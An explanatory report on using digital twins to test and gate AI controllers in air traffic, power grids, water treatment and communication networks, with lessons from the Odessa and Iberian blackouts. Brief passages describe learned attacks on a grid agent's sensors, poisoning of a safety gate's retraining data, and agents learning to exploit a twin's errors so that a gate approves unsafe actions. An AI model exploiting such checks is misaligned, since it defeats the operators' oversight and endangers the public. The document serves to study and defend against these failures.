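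For testing an agent, the spread of simulated flights matters as much as the best prediction. Pepper and colleagues compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to descend, using real flights held out of the training data. The Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which the simulated times would have to shift to match the real ones, was 31.8 seconds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, meaning that at some point the proportions of real and simulated flights that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points. The researchers concede that such distances are hard to interpret. Regulators have not yet published limits to compare them with.

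The researchers separately checked the twin against the training college's simulator, whose exercises it also reproduces. Trainees had run each of 31 exercises 32 times. The researchers gave the twin's aircraft the same instructions at the same times and measured how far they strayed from the simulator's aircraft. Instructors suggested that differences below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically would hardly affect which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well below both limits.

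Averages can hide large errors in individual aircraft, so Carvell and colleagues checked each aircraft in the three exercises used in the agents' exam. In the worst exercise, 7.9% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the team inspected these by hand to make sure that no conflict had appeared or vanished. This is good evidence that the agents sat nearly the same exam as human trainees. However, the check compared two simulators, and the exam is set in a fictional sector called Medway, so the results don't show how closely the twin matches real flights over London.

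### The assurance case

To organise this evidence, the project is building an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some required property. Engineers have used assurance cases for safety-critical systems for decades, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority recommends them. An assurance case starts with a goal claim and the context in which it should hold. Its builders then break the goal into smaller, testable claims, attach evidence to each, and record their assumptions and their reasons for choosing each measure. A critic can then dispute a particular step instead of the whole system.

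Bluebird's goal claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses, mainly training and testing AI agents. Keane and colleagues divide the argument into four parts, each depending on the one before: the incoming data, the virtual airspace built from the data, the predicted flight paths, and the agents. This helps engineers trace an error to its source. For example, the data sometimes record "descend when ready" as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft would start descending too early and the flight model would seem to be at fault. The team corrects these labels using radar data, which show how long the real aircraft waited.

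The same structure helps when a component changes. The twin can use a language model to write test scenarios, and the case has a separate claim for each language model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore require new evidence about the scenarios, but the evidence on aircraft descents would remain valid. Keane and colleagues also want the twin to detect when live conditions fall outside the range covered by its evidence and warn the agents, which might then hand back control.

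The case is unfinished and does not cover safety. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use, and they describe the case as a map of the evidence still to be produced. A related case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, covers whether people can understand one of the project's agents. Pepper and colleagues say it is unclear whether regulators should assess a twin and its agents separately or together, since unexpected behaviour could emerge from their interaction.

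### The agents' exam

NATS trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises, followed by assessed exercises they have not seen. The researchers adapted this assessment for AI agents over 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. Each agent directed traffic for three 30-minute runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor read the reports and graded the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in four competencies. The researchers left out communication and human factors, on which trainees are also graded.

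Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient routes that satisfy a set of constraints. Hawk's developers then revised it, and it took the exam again in August. In the table, "pass" means a satisfactory grade and "fail" an unsatisfactory one.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
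|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Falcon, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The written reports were more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, the assessor noted three aircraft that had left Hawk's sector at the wrong height, one of them so far out that it affected two other sectors. The developers gave exit heights a higher priority, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. The assessor had also found Hawk's plans short-sighted, so the developers made it look for conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, which was praised in the August report.

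The improvement is probably real, since the reports link it to specific changes in behaviour, but its size is uncertain. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably repeated the same ones after its developers had read detailed comments on its first attempt. The developers also changed several things at once, and there were too few runs to separate the effects. Neither round included an agent trained by trial and error, although the project has developed some. When Hawk fails, its developers can find and rewrite the rule responsible, but they would probably have to retrain a neural network, which could alter behaviour the assessor had already approved.

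In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation industry's trade body, NATS's Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned in the first round so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent responded quickly but failed because it struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blames a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method. That is plausible, but the published results do not compare the same agent with short and long planning horizons. The team would not have needed the limit in a simulator that paused during the agent's computations.

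### What the assessors noticed

Hawk and Falcon failed on safety for runs in which no aircraft came too close to another. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk, and several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety.

Human controllers learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no others followed. If one aircraft is climbing towards the path of a second, a careful controller clears it only to 1,000 feet below the second aircraft, then lets it continue once they have passed. An AI agent could instead clear it for the full climb and plan to turn it aside two minutes later. If the turn comes in time, the aircraft never get too close and a count of lost separations stays at zero, even though the plan depends on a working radio, a prompt pilot and a correct forecast of the climb.

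The twin automatically counts lost separations and measures some indicators of assured safety, but Pepper and colleagues say that these measures cannot fully capture whether a decision was appropriate. The researchers hope to turn more of the instructors' judgement into numbers. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) already provides some of the necessary calculation. It uses the twin to project aircraft forward from their last instructions, with a band of uncertainty around each climb or descent, to find pairs that a controller needs to consider together. A similar calculation could flag any instruction that would be unsafe if no further instruction followed, although its results would still need checking against instructors' verdicts.

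Such a measure would be valuable because human assessment is slow. Even if the exam exercises were a random sample of live operations, three runs without a loss of separation would show, with 95% confidence, only that losses occur in no more than 63% of runs. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so if the agent could keep up, 1,000 half-hour runs would take ten hours. If none of them had a loss of separation, the upper limit would fall to 0.3%. Instructors would need 500 hours to watch the same runs. For now, only the automatic measures can cover thousands of runs, although it was the instructors' judgement that exposed the agents' most serious weakness.

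Assessors also disagree with one another. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Kendall's W, another measure of agreement, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement was far above chance, and the researchers call it strong, but "moderate" seems fairer. A single instructor's score is too unreliable to detect a small change between two versions of an agent. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees, which suggests that unfamiliar machine behaviour did not confuse them.

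### The live trial planned for 2026

Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the project's next major step would be a trial with live traffic. An agent would receive real-time data through a one-way link and send instructions only to simulated aircraft in the twin. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the human controllers handling the same traffic at NATS's Swanwick centre.

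There is no public sign that this trial has taken place. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still listed it as an aim and said that the software for handling live data was under development. NATS's March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), reports two awards for the project but does not mention a live trial. The project has since released an open-source version of the twin, Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, and launched a competition for agents that run in it. The twin's first live use was in recruitment, when NATS used a platform based on it to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026).

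In an earlier trial using recorded traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta give no figures. The controllers helped correct the twin, for instance by pointing out that a sector was the wrong shape or that an aircraft would not have entered where it did.

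A live trial would show whether an agent can cope with late data, imperfect forecasts and that day's traffic. It would be less direct than ordinary shadow running, because the simulated aircraft would diverge from the real one as soon as the agent gave an instruction that the human controller did not. After that, any comparison between agent and controller would depend on the twin's flight model, including its errors in simulating descent.

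### What the twin leaves out

The twin simplifies the lower airspace around London's airports, where traffic is more dynamic. Keane and colleagues exclude military, police and emergency flights, except where they affect civil traffic. The twin also cannot yet simulate holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, or conditional instructions, such as a speed to adopt 12 miles before a given point. It treats an instruction to fly at "this speed or greater" as "exactly this speed". Users have to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand. The twin is likely to be least realistic on disrupted days, when controllers are busiest and several of these gaps matter most.

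The twin also doesn't reproduce how controllers talk to pilots by radio. Real controllers speak over a shared frequency, one message at a time, and listen to each pilot repeat the instruction, while agents in the twin send text and can issue several instructions at once. An agent could therefore do well in the exam by resolving a conflict with five simultaneous instructions, but in live service the fifth pilot would have to wait for the other four exchanges. That delay would be especially dangerous if the agent relied on later instructions to keep aircraft apart, a habit for which the assessors marked down both Hawk and Falcon.

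The agents also did not have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors in the exam, because the researchers fixed in advance the height and place at which each aircraft should leave. The published exam results cover one agent at a time in a single fictional sector. The project still aims to run trials in which several agents control adjoining real-world sectors.

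## What have twins shown in power grids, industrial plants and communication networks?

The power-grid counterpart to Project Bluebird is AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI assistants for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include the grid operators TenneT and RTE. The project tests its power-grid agents in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator built for a series of competitions in running a power network. Every five minutes of simulated time, an agent reads demand, generation and power flows, and can relieve an overloaded line by switching connections at substations.

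### Congestion on power grids

As part of this project, Tjhay and colleagues tested the agent that withstood random sensor faults but not learned attacks. They also measured how many of the agent's decisions changed and how long the grid took to recover. They compared the disturbed grid with the same grid under an agent with correct readings. Recovery time runs from when the two grids were least alike to when they were most alike again. The table converts it from five-minute steps to hours.

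| Disturbance | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, from least to most frequent | 6 to 34 | 24 to 28 hours |
| Small shifts in every reading | 2 | 38 hours |
| Learned attacks | 53 | 88 hours |

The small shifts moved each reading by up to 10%, in whichever direction made the agent's best action look worse. They changed few decisions, but the grid still took longer to recover than after random faults. The learned attacks could also replace a reading with zero or a very large number. A control room's routine data checks might catch such values, so the 88 hours may overstate the danger. The tests also left out the human dispatcher, who would accept or reject each recommendation in the project's intended use.

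GridOptions, an AI tool for managing grid congestion, is already in use in a control room. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed by a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It offers staff several plans for avoiding congestion up to 24 hours ahead, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Staff choose a plan and carry it out themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability, so it has not yet had the kind of testing that Tjhay and colleagues gave a research agent.

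### Using a twin to check every action

Engineers usually test a change in a twin before release and then rely on the result. They can also keep the twin running after release as a gate that simulates each action an AI component proposes and blocks any that would cause problems. The gate only has to check one action in the current situation, whereas a test before release has to cover every situation the component may encounter, including rare ones that thousands of successful runs can miss. But the gate may have only seconds for each check, and it needs accurate data on the live system's current state. It also becomes part of the control system, so engineers have to test changes to the twin as carefully as changes to the AI component.

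If the load-shedding model failed once in every 1,000 five-minute updates, it would propose about 100 unsafe actions a year. A gate that catches 90% of them would let about 10 reach the grid. If the gate also wrongly blocked 1% of safe actions, it would stop about three a day, which is harmless only if doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing after a power station fails could allow the blackout that load shedding is meant to prevent, so the gate would have to switch to a fallback control when it blocks an action.

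The assumed 90% may be too high if the agent was trained in the same twin. An agent can learn during training to exploit the twin's errors, and a gate with the same errors would approve the resulting actions. A gate that checks one agent at a time may also miss conflicts between AI controllers.

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, built a system that tests a language model's plans on a copy of a power grid. When a line is overloaded or a voltage is out of range, the model proposes a series of actions, such as operating switches, adding batteries or cutting demand. Another program applies them to the copy, and a standard solver calculates the new voltages and power flows. A validator approves the plan if it solves the problem without creating others. Otherwise, it returns the copy to its earlier state and the language model tries again.

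The researchers tried six language models on standard test networks of up to 69 nodes, with as many as 29 simultaneous problems. Four models solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. All six had the same gate, but it did not make up for weak planning because it could only reject bad plans, and the model still had to find a good one.

The experiment gives little evidence of how well such a gate would protect a real grid. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many plans the validator rejected or how the models performed without it. The validator also worked on an exact copy of the simulated grid, whereas models of real grids have sometimes failed to reproduce real disturbances. The solver calculates only the steady state after each action, so it would miss a brief collapse in frequency. Some plans also depended on placing a new battery, which control room staff could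 hardly do in seconds. The researchers call the system an exploration, and it has not run a live grid.

The fastest model resolved a scenario in under 6 seconds on average, and the two largest took over 16 seconds. These times include planning, so the check alone took less time. A 16-second delay is short enough for a dispatcher who reviews the grid every five minutes but too long for automatic load shedding.

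The utility in the load-shedding example could avoid the delay by having the twin check the relay settings instead of each action. Whenever the model proposed new amounts of load to shed at each stage, the twin would simulate the loss of each large generator with those amounts. The relays would keep the old settings until the new ones had passed. They would respond to an emergency as quickly as before, though their settings might be slightly out of date.

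### A gate for a water treatment plant

Industrial controllers often leave far less time for a check. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for a water treatment plant whose controllers read their inputs and update their outputs every half second. The AI component defends the plant against intruders by changing the network addresses of its equipment every few minutes, so that any map an intruder has made goes out of date. Each change briefly disrupts communication, and if a valve is moving at the time, it may spend a full cycle in the wrong position.

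The twin is a neural network trained on five days of records from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. It predicts the next ten seconds, and the gate blocks any change of address that might take the process outside its limits. For example, the level in one tank must stay between 500 and 800 mm. The gate subtracts a safety margin of 30 mm at each end, plus about 11 mm for forecasting error, so the predicted level must be between about 541 and 759 mm. On data held out of training, the twin's error exceeded that 11 mm allowance only 1% of the time. By the end of training, the gate was rejecting about 10% of proposed changes. After a rejection, the equipment keeps its current addresses, which is safe in this case.

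In 50 simulated half-hour runs, the process never left its limits. It left them 5 times under an earlier learned method with no gate, and 16 times when the addresses changed every minute regardless of conditions. Even with no violations in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% of runs. The comparison with the earlier method is also inconclusive, because the p-value would be about 0.06 even if that method's five violations fell in five different runs.

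The steadiness of the process is better evidence. The mean squared error in controlling the water's acidity was 0.048 with the gate, 0.920 with the earlier method and 0.042 with no address changes. Some of this improvement probably comes from keeping the old addresses working until messages already in transit have arrived.

The researchers allowed 50 milliseconds to decide on and install each change. By a deliberately pessimistic estimate, a powerful workstation needed 37 milliseconds. They expect two cheaper processors to run the twin within the limit if it makes its predictions in a single batch, but they measured the whole process only on the workstation. The gate also weakened the defence slightly, because every blocked change helps the intruder. An intruder's probes found a working address 14.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% under the earlier method.

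Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues trained their twin on plant records but tested it on a separate simulator built from the equipment's documented characteristics. Unlike the gate in Grid-Agent, this twin could be wrong about the process it was checking, so its clean record is more informative. However, it has not controlled the real plant, and its ten-second forecast could miss harm that develops more slowly.

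An attacker could also target the gate. The researchers simulated attacks that corrupted 10% of the records used to retrain the twin, and about 79% of these attacks got an unsafe change approved. They reduced this to about 12% by adding checks that the flow into and out of a tank matched the change in its volume. An attacker who falsified both the sensor readings and the command logs could still defeat those checks.

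Proposals for data centres include similar gates. In *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026), software decides where to run AI workloads within fixed limits on carbon, water and power, and a twin validates each configuration change before it takes effect. A companion survey, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), describes twins doing the same check between AI agents and equipment. The first paper relies on scenario analysis and the second is a tutorial, so neither provides evidence that the gate works.

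### Emulating communication networks

Network operators have more experience using twins to test changes to live systems, partly because much of a network's behaviour comes from software that can run elsewhere. An emulator runs the software of real switches and routers on ordinary servers, connects the copies the way the real devices are connected, and loads the live configuration. Engineers try a planned change there first and see where traffic would go. Most of these changes do not involve AI, but like AI changes, they can be small edits whose effects depend on the rest of the system.

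*CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes the emulator Microsoft built for its cloud network. It attributes large outages to device failures, faulty device software, configuration errors, unproven management tools and human mistakes. According to Microsoft's *Eliminating network downtime*, engineers used CrystalNet to rehearse moving regional networks to a new design without interrupting customers' traffic. The engineers found several bugs in their tools and scripts during the rehearsal, and the live migration caused no incidents. The rehearsal clearly helped, but Microsoft's account includes no comparison to show how many incidents it prevented.

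Emulating a whole cloud network would cost too much, so CrystalNet looks for a boundary beyond which it can safely leave devices out. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found that this approach did not suit its network. In *Crescent*, Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) analysed three years of the company's incidents, on the order of 100, and estimated that CrystalNet's method could have missed about 60% of those caused by changes.

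Changes had caused about a third of the incidents. Of these, 30% involved often undocumented behaviour specific to one vendor's devices, and more than 90% occurred on core devices, which connect data centres to one another and to outside networks. Crescent, ByteDance's emulator, therefore copies every core device and a sample of the more standardised devices inside data centres. These make up less than 2% of the company's network devices, but still number in the thousands.

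In one incident, an operator diverted traffic from a switch by disabling its connections to its neighbours, then re-enabled them. On that vendor's software, disabling the connections also deleted the configuration lines that linked them to a routing policy, and re-enabling them did not restore those lines. One route then looked shorter than the others, so all the traffic took it and overloaded a link. A reviewer would have expected the second command to undo the first. An emulator running the vendor's own software could have revealed the fault if it also included the neighbouring devices.

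ByteDance introduced Crescent in the second half of 2020 and made it compulsory for critical changes around mid-2022. Gao and colleagues show that incidents per thousand changes fell steadily over that period. This is some of the best evidence that testing in a twin helps, because it comes from years of changes to a live network. However, the number of switches grew 7.5-fold in three and a half years, and the number of changes grew even faster. If many of the additional changes were routine, the rate would have fallen anyway. A better test would compare similar changes made before Crescent became compulsory, some of which went through it and some of which did not.

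Crescent misses congestion, delays and uneven sharing of traffic between links, as well as hardware failures and faults in separate management software. One of its emulated devices also once sent messages to the live monitoring system, which could not distinguish it from a real device and raised false alarms about failed links. Test systems need to be isolated from live ones even when they control no physical equipment.

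To test a controller that responds to traffic well, an emulator needs to include traffic. *MirrorNet* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of Tencent's long-distance network that also includes its traffic and routing software. The twin stores occasional snapshots and the events between them, so engineers can reconstruct the network as it was at any given second. Tencent has used it for more than two years.

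One use of MirrorNet closely resembles changing a threshold in an AI component. Tencent's controller moves traffic when one link is much busier than another. If the threshold is too low, the controller moves traffic for little benefit, and each move can cause about 100 milliseconds of packet loss. Engineers used to try values such as 10%, 20% and 15% on part of the live network, which could take months. They now use MirrorNet to choose the value before applying it, and Miao and colleagues report that this eliminated 95% of unnecessary moves. The controller uses a conventional algorithm, not a trained model, but to test either one, the twin would have to reproduce the same feedback between decisions and traffic.

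MirrorNet also helped explain a fault that engineers had been unable to trace. A link's capacity had fallen from 1,000 to 500 gigabits per second while it was carrying 600. The controller did not move the extra 100 to other links, and those data were lost. Engineers had assumed the other links were full. When they recreated the failure in the twin, they found that those links had room, but a bug in a memory-saving shortcut had kept the controller from using it.

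### The projected 70% fall in outages

Vendors promote network twins with a much larger claim. NetBrain, which sells network automation software, quotes a Gartner projection in *What It Takes to Earn Trust in Agentic NetOps* that organisations which model their configuration and software updates in twins will reduce unplanned outages by 70% through 2028. The trade article *Network digital twin technology faces headwinds* repeats the figure but says such organisations "can" achieve it.

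According to Bitpipe's trade article *Network digital twins*, Gartner estimated that less than 1% of enterprises used network twins for testing or validation in 2023 and predicted that 15% would by 2027. Gartner can therefore have had few users to measure. The article says adoption has been largely limited to large, complex environments that can justify the cost, so results there may not carry over to smaller companies.

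The 70% figure also looks too high compared with ByteDance's records. If changes cause a share s of outages and testing prevents a fraction c of those, total outages fall by s × c. Changes caused about one third of incidents at ByteDance, so even a perfect test of every change would have reduced incidents by only about 33%. For a twin that catches 90% of bad changes to reduce outages by 70%, changes would have to cause at least 78% of outages.

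Some companies may be in that position, since the causes of outages differ between networks. Twins can also prevent some outages that do not begin with a change. By simulating failed links and devices on Crescent, ByteDance found a border device with a missing setting that could have sent traffic in a loop after certain links failed. Preventing such outages could raise the total reduction above s × c, but twins would have to prevent a great many of them to more than double it.

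Other favourable reports are hard to compare with Gartner's figure. *Digital twins take the risk out of network operations*, from the telecoms industry association TM Forum, says that China Mobile Henan reduced network change faults caused by human error to zero after it began testing its plans in a twin. That result is much more impressive if there used to be dozens of such faults a year than if there were two. The figure also excludes outages with other causes.

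A more direct check is to make the same change on real equipment. In *Digital Twin*, the test laboratory EANTC describes doing this for several scenarios. It simulated each change, then applied it to a physical network to see whether the prediction was correct. Such tests can show whether a twin predicts well, but not how many outages it would prevent in a company's daily work.

### Pepelnjak's objection

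Ivan Pepelnjak, a network engineer who writes the ipSpace.net blog, thinks most companies would be solving the wrong problem by building a full digital twin of their network. In *Network Digital Twins Work Best in PowerPoint*, he argues that a well-designed network does not need one, because a small test network with one device for each role can represent it. Most networks, however, have accumulated exceptions over years or decades. A test network then has to include every variation, or it will miss the one device on which a change goes wrong, and it may end up as large as the real network. He advises companies to standardise their services and configurations first, then build a small virtual lab and decide what tests to run in it.

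In *Network Digital Twins* (2025), he also complains that virtual versions of network devices often have different interface names from the hardware, support fewer connections and handle traffic differently from the real chips. ByteDance's experience supports him on both the technical limits and the difficulty of getting started. The company took almost two years to make Crescent compulsory, and a lack of suitable software from vendors was one of the main reasons.

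A reader replied to the 2025 post with a counterexample. The reader's scripts build a virtual copy of a production network from the company's inventory database, and the copy's routing tables exactly match the real ones. The reader tests routing policies and link costs on the copy, but concedes that it took a lot of work and has a limited scope. Pepelnjak welcomed the result but called it a perfect use case, because the devices were small and the tests covered only routing.

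A stronger answer comes from Tencent, whose network consists of four parallel parts, called planes. Engineers wanted to take each plane out of service in turn for an update. The procedure worked on three planes but caused packet loss on the fourth, where a configuration error made one router handle traffic differently from the others. A laboratory built from the intended design, as Pepelnjak recommends, would not have contained that error, but a twin that copied the actual configuration of all four planes could have revealed it. Tencent now tests changes this way.

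Standardising the network might have removed the error before it caused harm, so Pepelnjak's advice is still good, especially for a company that could not afford to build anything like MirrorNet. But Miao and colleagues report that temporary maintenance and operational mistakes keep creating new differences between planes, some of which last for months. Even a company that has standardised its network will still need to compare its test model with the live configuration before each important change.

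## How far do results in a twin hold in the live system?

A change that passes its tests in a twin can still fail in service if the twin predicts the physical process wrongly or if the live AI component differs from the one the engineers tested. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. In a power grid, for example, the twin's solar farms might stay connected when the real ones would trip, and the live component might run on an older software library than the tested one.

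### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, for instance by halving the time step and confirming that the answer barely changes. Validation means comparing the program's predictions with measurements from the real system to judge whether the equations are good enough for the intended use. A grid model that assumes solar farms never trip would fail validation even if it passed verification. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far each prediction could be from the truth.

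Keane and colleagues distinguish a twin's fidelity from its accuracy, which is how closely the twin matches recorded data. Their airspace twin predicts a range of outcomes, so they would judge its accuracy partly by how often the actual outcome falls within that range.

Statisticians often write the relation between a model and a measurement as

y(x) = m(x, θ) + b(x) + ε,

where y is the observed value under conditions x, m is the model's output, θ stands for the settings that engineers can adjust, b is the systematic error of the model and ε is noise. Noise averages out over many measurements. Systematic error does not, and it can be tiny under some conditions and large under others.

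Engineers calibrate a twin by choosing the θ that best matches past data, which can hide the systematic error. Suppose that on a small grid, losing x hundred megawatts of generation makes the frequency fall by 0.05x + 0.005x² Hz, because larger losses use up the spare capacity of the remaining generators. The twin leaves out this effect and assumes the fall is θx. The engineers fit θ to ordinary losses of 100, 200 and 300 MW and get 0.0629.

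| Generation lost | Real fall in frequency | Twin's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0.055 Hz | 0.063 Hz | +0.008 Hz |
| 200 MW | 0.120 Hz | 0.126 Hz | +0.006 Hz |
| 300 MW | 0.195 Hz | 0.189 Hz | −0.006 Hz |
| 1,000 MW | 1.000 Hz | 0.629 Hz | −0.371 Hz |

If the readings are noisy by about 0.01 Hz, the twin looks excellent on ordinary days. But it underestimates the fall by more than a third in the emergency that the load-shedding scheme exists for. Data from thousands of small losses would make things worse in one respect, because the engineers would know θ very precisely and the stated uncertainty would shrink, while the prediction for 1,000 MW stayed just as wrong.

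Engineers should therefore score a twin separately on disturbances, even if they have only a few. Suppose a twin gives ranges meant to contain the real outcome 90% of the time. If the ranges actually contained it only half the time, the chance of their being right in all of five disturbances would be about 3%. If they contained it 70% of the time, the chance would be 17%, so five successes would be encouraging but not conclusive.

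### The Odessa disturbances

Solar farms connect to the grid through inverters, whose control software can cut output within a fraction of a second if the voltage or frequency looks abnormal. On 9 May 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, caused solar farms up to 200 miles away to cut their output in this way. According to Schlottmann's *Odessa Disturbance, NERC Report of Key Findings*, this was the first widespread loss of solar output observed on the Texas grid. NERC is responsible for the reliability of North America's power grids.

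NAES's *Odessa Disturbance* reports that the solar farms lost 1,112 MW, almost 25% of their output, and took about eight minutes to recover. The loss was only 2.3% of the 47,434 MW of demand at the time, but it mattered to engineers because the plants had tripped in ways that the models their owners had submitted did not show. A larger disturbance of the same kind followed near Odessa in June 2022.

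Records from normal days could hardly have exposed the fault in those models. Sunlight determines most of a solar farm's output on those days, so a model can match months of data without including any of the rules by which the inverters disconnect. A wrong disconnection setting affects the data only when a disturbance triggers it.

For the utility in the load-shedding example, an error like this would affect every emergency test. The frequency of a grid begins to fall at a rate of

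f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the power lost, S the total rating of the spinning generators and H the number of seconds for which their rotating masses could supply that rating. Take a 60 Hz grid with H equal to 4 seconds and S equal to 50,000 MW. When a 1,000 MW power station fails, the frequency starts to fall at 0.15 Hz per second. If the same fault also trips 1,112 MW of solar power, the rate is about 0.32 Hz per second, and at a constant rate the frequency would be 0.5 Hz below normal after 1.6 seconds instead of 3.3. A twin without the inverters' disconnection rules would give the AI component twice as long to act as it would really have.

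NERC's first recommendation after the 2021 event was that companies adopt guidelines it had already published, according to NAES. Some of these covered how planners should treat inverters. So the weakness came partly from companies' practices, and a utility can address it by asking each plant for its current inverter settings and checking the plant's model against recordings of real faults.

### The Iberian blackout

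On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The loss was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve both rising voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. Nobody therefore had a recording of an earlier blackout of this kind to check a model against.

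The cascade depended on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many generators in Spain were absorbing it, so when they tripped, the voltage rose and tripped others. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), except for the first row, which comes from Albustami and Taha's *The Iberian Blackout* (2025).

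| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Generation of 355 MW trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Generation of 727 MW trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

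The renewable plants in the first row ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, reactive power is about 0.2 times output, so Albustami and Taha calculate that cutting output by 500 MW changed reactive power by about 100 Mvar (the unit for reactive power). The smaller Granada trip removed 165 Mvar of reactive power absorption.

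A twin could have contained all of this and still have failed to predict the first trip. Just before that trip, the voltage on the 400 kV network at Granada was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV, so a test that compared only transmission voltages with the official limit would have passed. But overvoltage relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or behind a transformer, and Albustami and Taha point out that control rooms generally don't monitor that voltage.

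The twin would also have needed the real protection settings. ENTSO-E found that many of these differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. If engineers had filled in the required values where they lacked the real ones, they would have modelled a safer grid than the real one. Tencent's engineers faced the same problem with the router whose configuration differed from the intended design, but Tencent owned its routers and could copy their settings. A grid operator has to get these settings from hundreds of other companies, and it can see very little of the rooftop solar panels and other generators below 1 MW, some of which also tripped.

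Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that even the panel investigating the blackout had difficulty obtaining high-quality records from several Spanish companies and still lacked some when it published its factual report in October 2025. Digital Substation adds that there were too few high-speed measurements to fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded the blackout. ENTSO-E lists better modelling of such oscillations among the panel's recommendations, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* also notes the call for improved grid models.

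### Reproducing a blackout and predicting one

Albustami and Taha say that existing simulation methods can reproduce cascades like the Iberian one if engineers know the models and the sequence of events. Reproducing a known cascade is much easier than testing a change, because an engineer about to release a new setting does not know what will fail next. An investigator can also adjust uncertain values until the simulation matches the recordings, and several combinations of values may match equally well. A fairer test would be to calibrate the model on events up to the Granada trip and then use it to predict the following 19 seconds. ENTSO-E's media briefing gives no figures on how closely any simulation matched the event.

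The panel did draw conclusions about conditions that had not occurred. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that "even with significantly higher inertia values" the grid would still have lost synchronism. Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency. The grid did not have that much inertia that day, so the finding must rest on a model. It is more convincing than a forecast of exact voltages would be, because only the direction of the result has to be right over a wide range of values.

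Albustami and Taha propose a way to look for such cascades beforehand. For each possible event, such as a plant tripping or an operator switching a line, their method calculates the voltage that every overvoltage relay would measure before slower controls could respond. On four standard test networks and a larger one with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within that time and never classed a plant as safe that then tripped. The large network reproduces the mechanism of the blackout, not the Spanish grid, and the researchers checked their results against fuller simulations. The results therefore show that the fast model agrees with a slower one, but not whether either would have matched what happened in Spain.

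The method's treatment of missing data would suit any twin. When it has too little information about a relay, it uses the range of values the relay could have. If the answer depends on where in that range the true value lies, it reports that the plant cannot be confirmed safe. Most acceptance tests have only two results, pass and fail. If they had a third, "not enough data", engineers who were missing a setting would ask the plant's owner for it instead of releasing the change based on a guess.

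A twin must also keep up with changes in the live grid. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the incident. Control rooms typically run their analysis software every five or ten minutes. If operators made a hundred changes in four hours, an average of two to four would fall between runs, and each result would describe a grid slightly different from the live one. EPRI, a research institute, did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, so its emphasis on the grid operator's conduct warrants some caution. The review also notes that the public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had, so outsiders cannot tell whether a simulation gave false reassurance that day.

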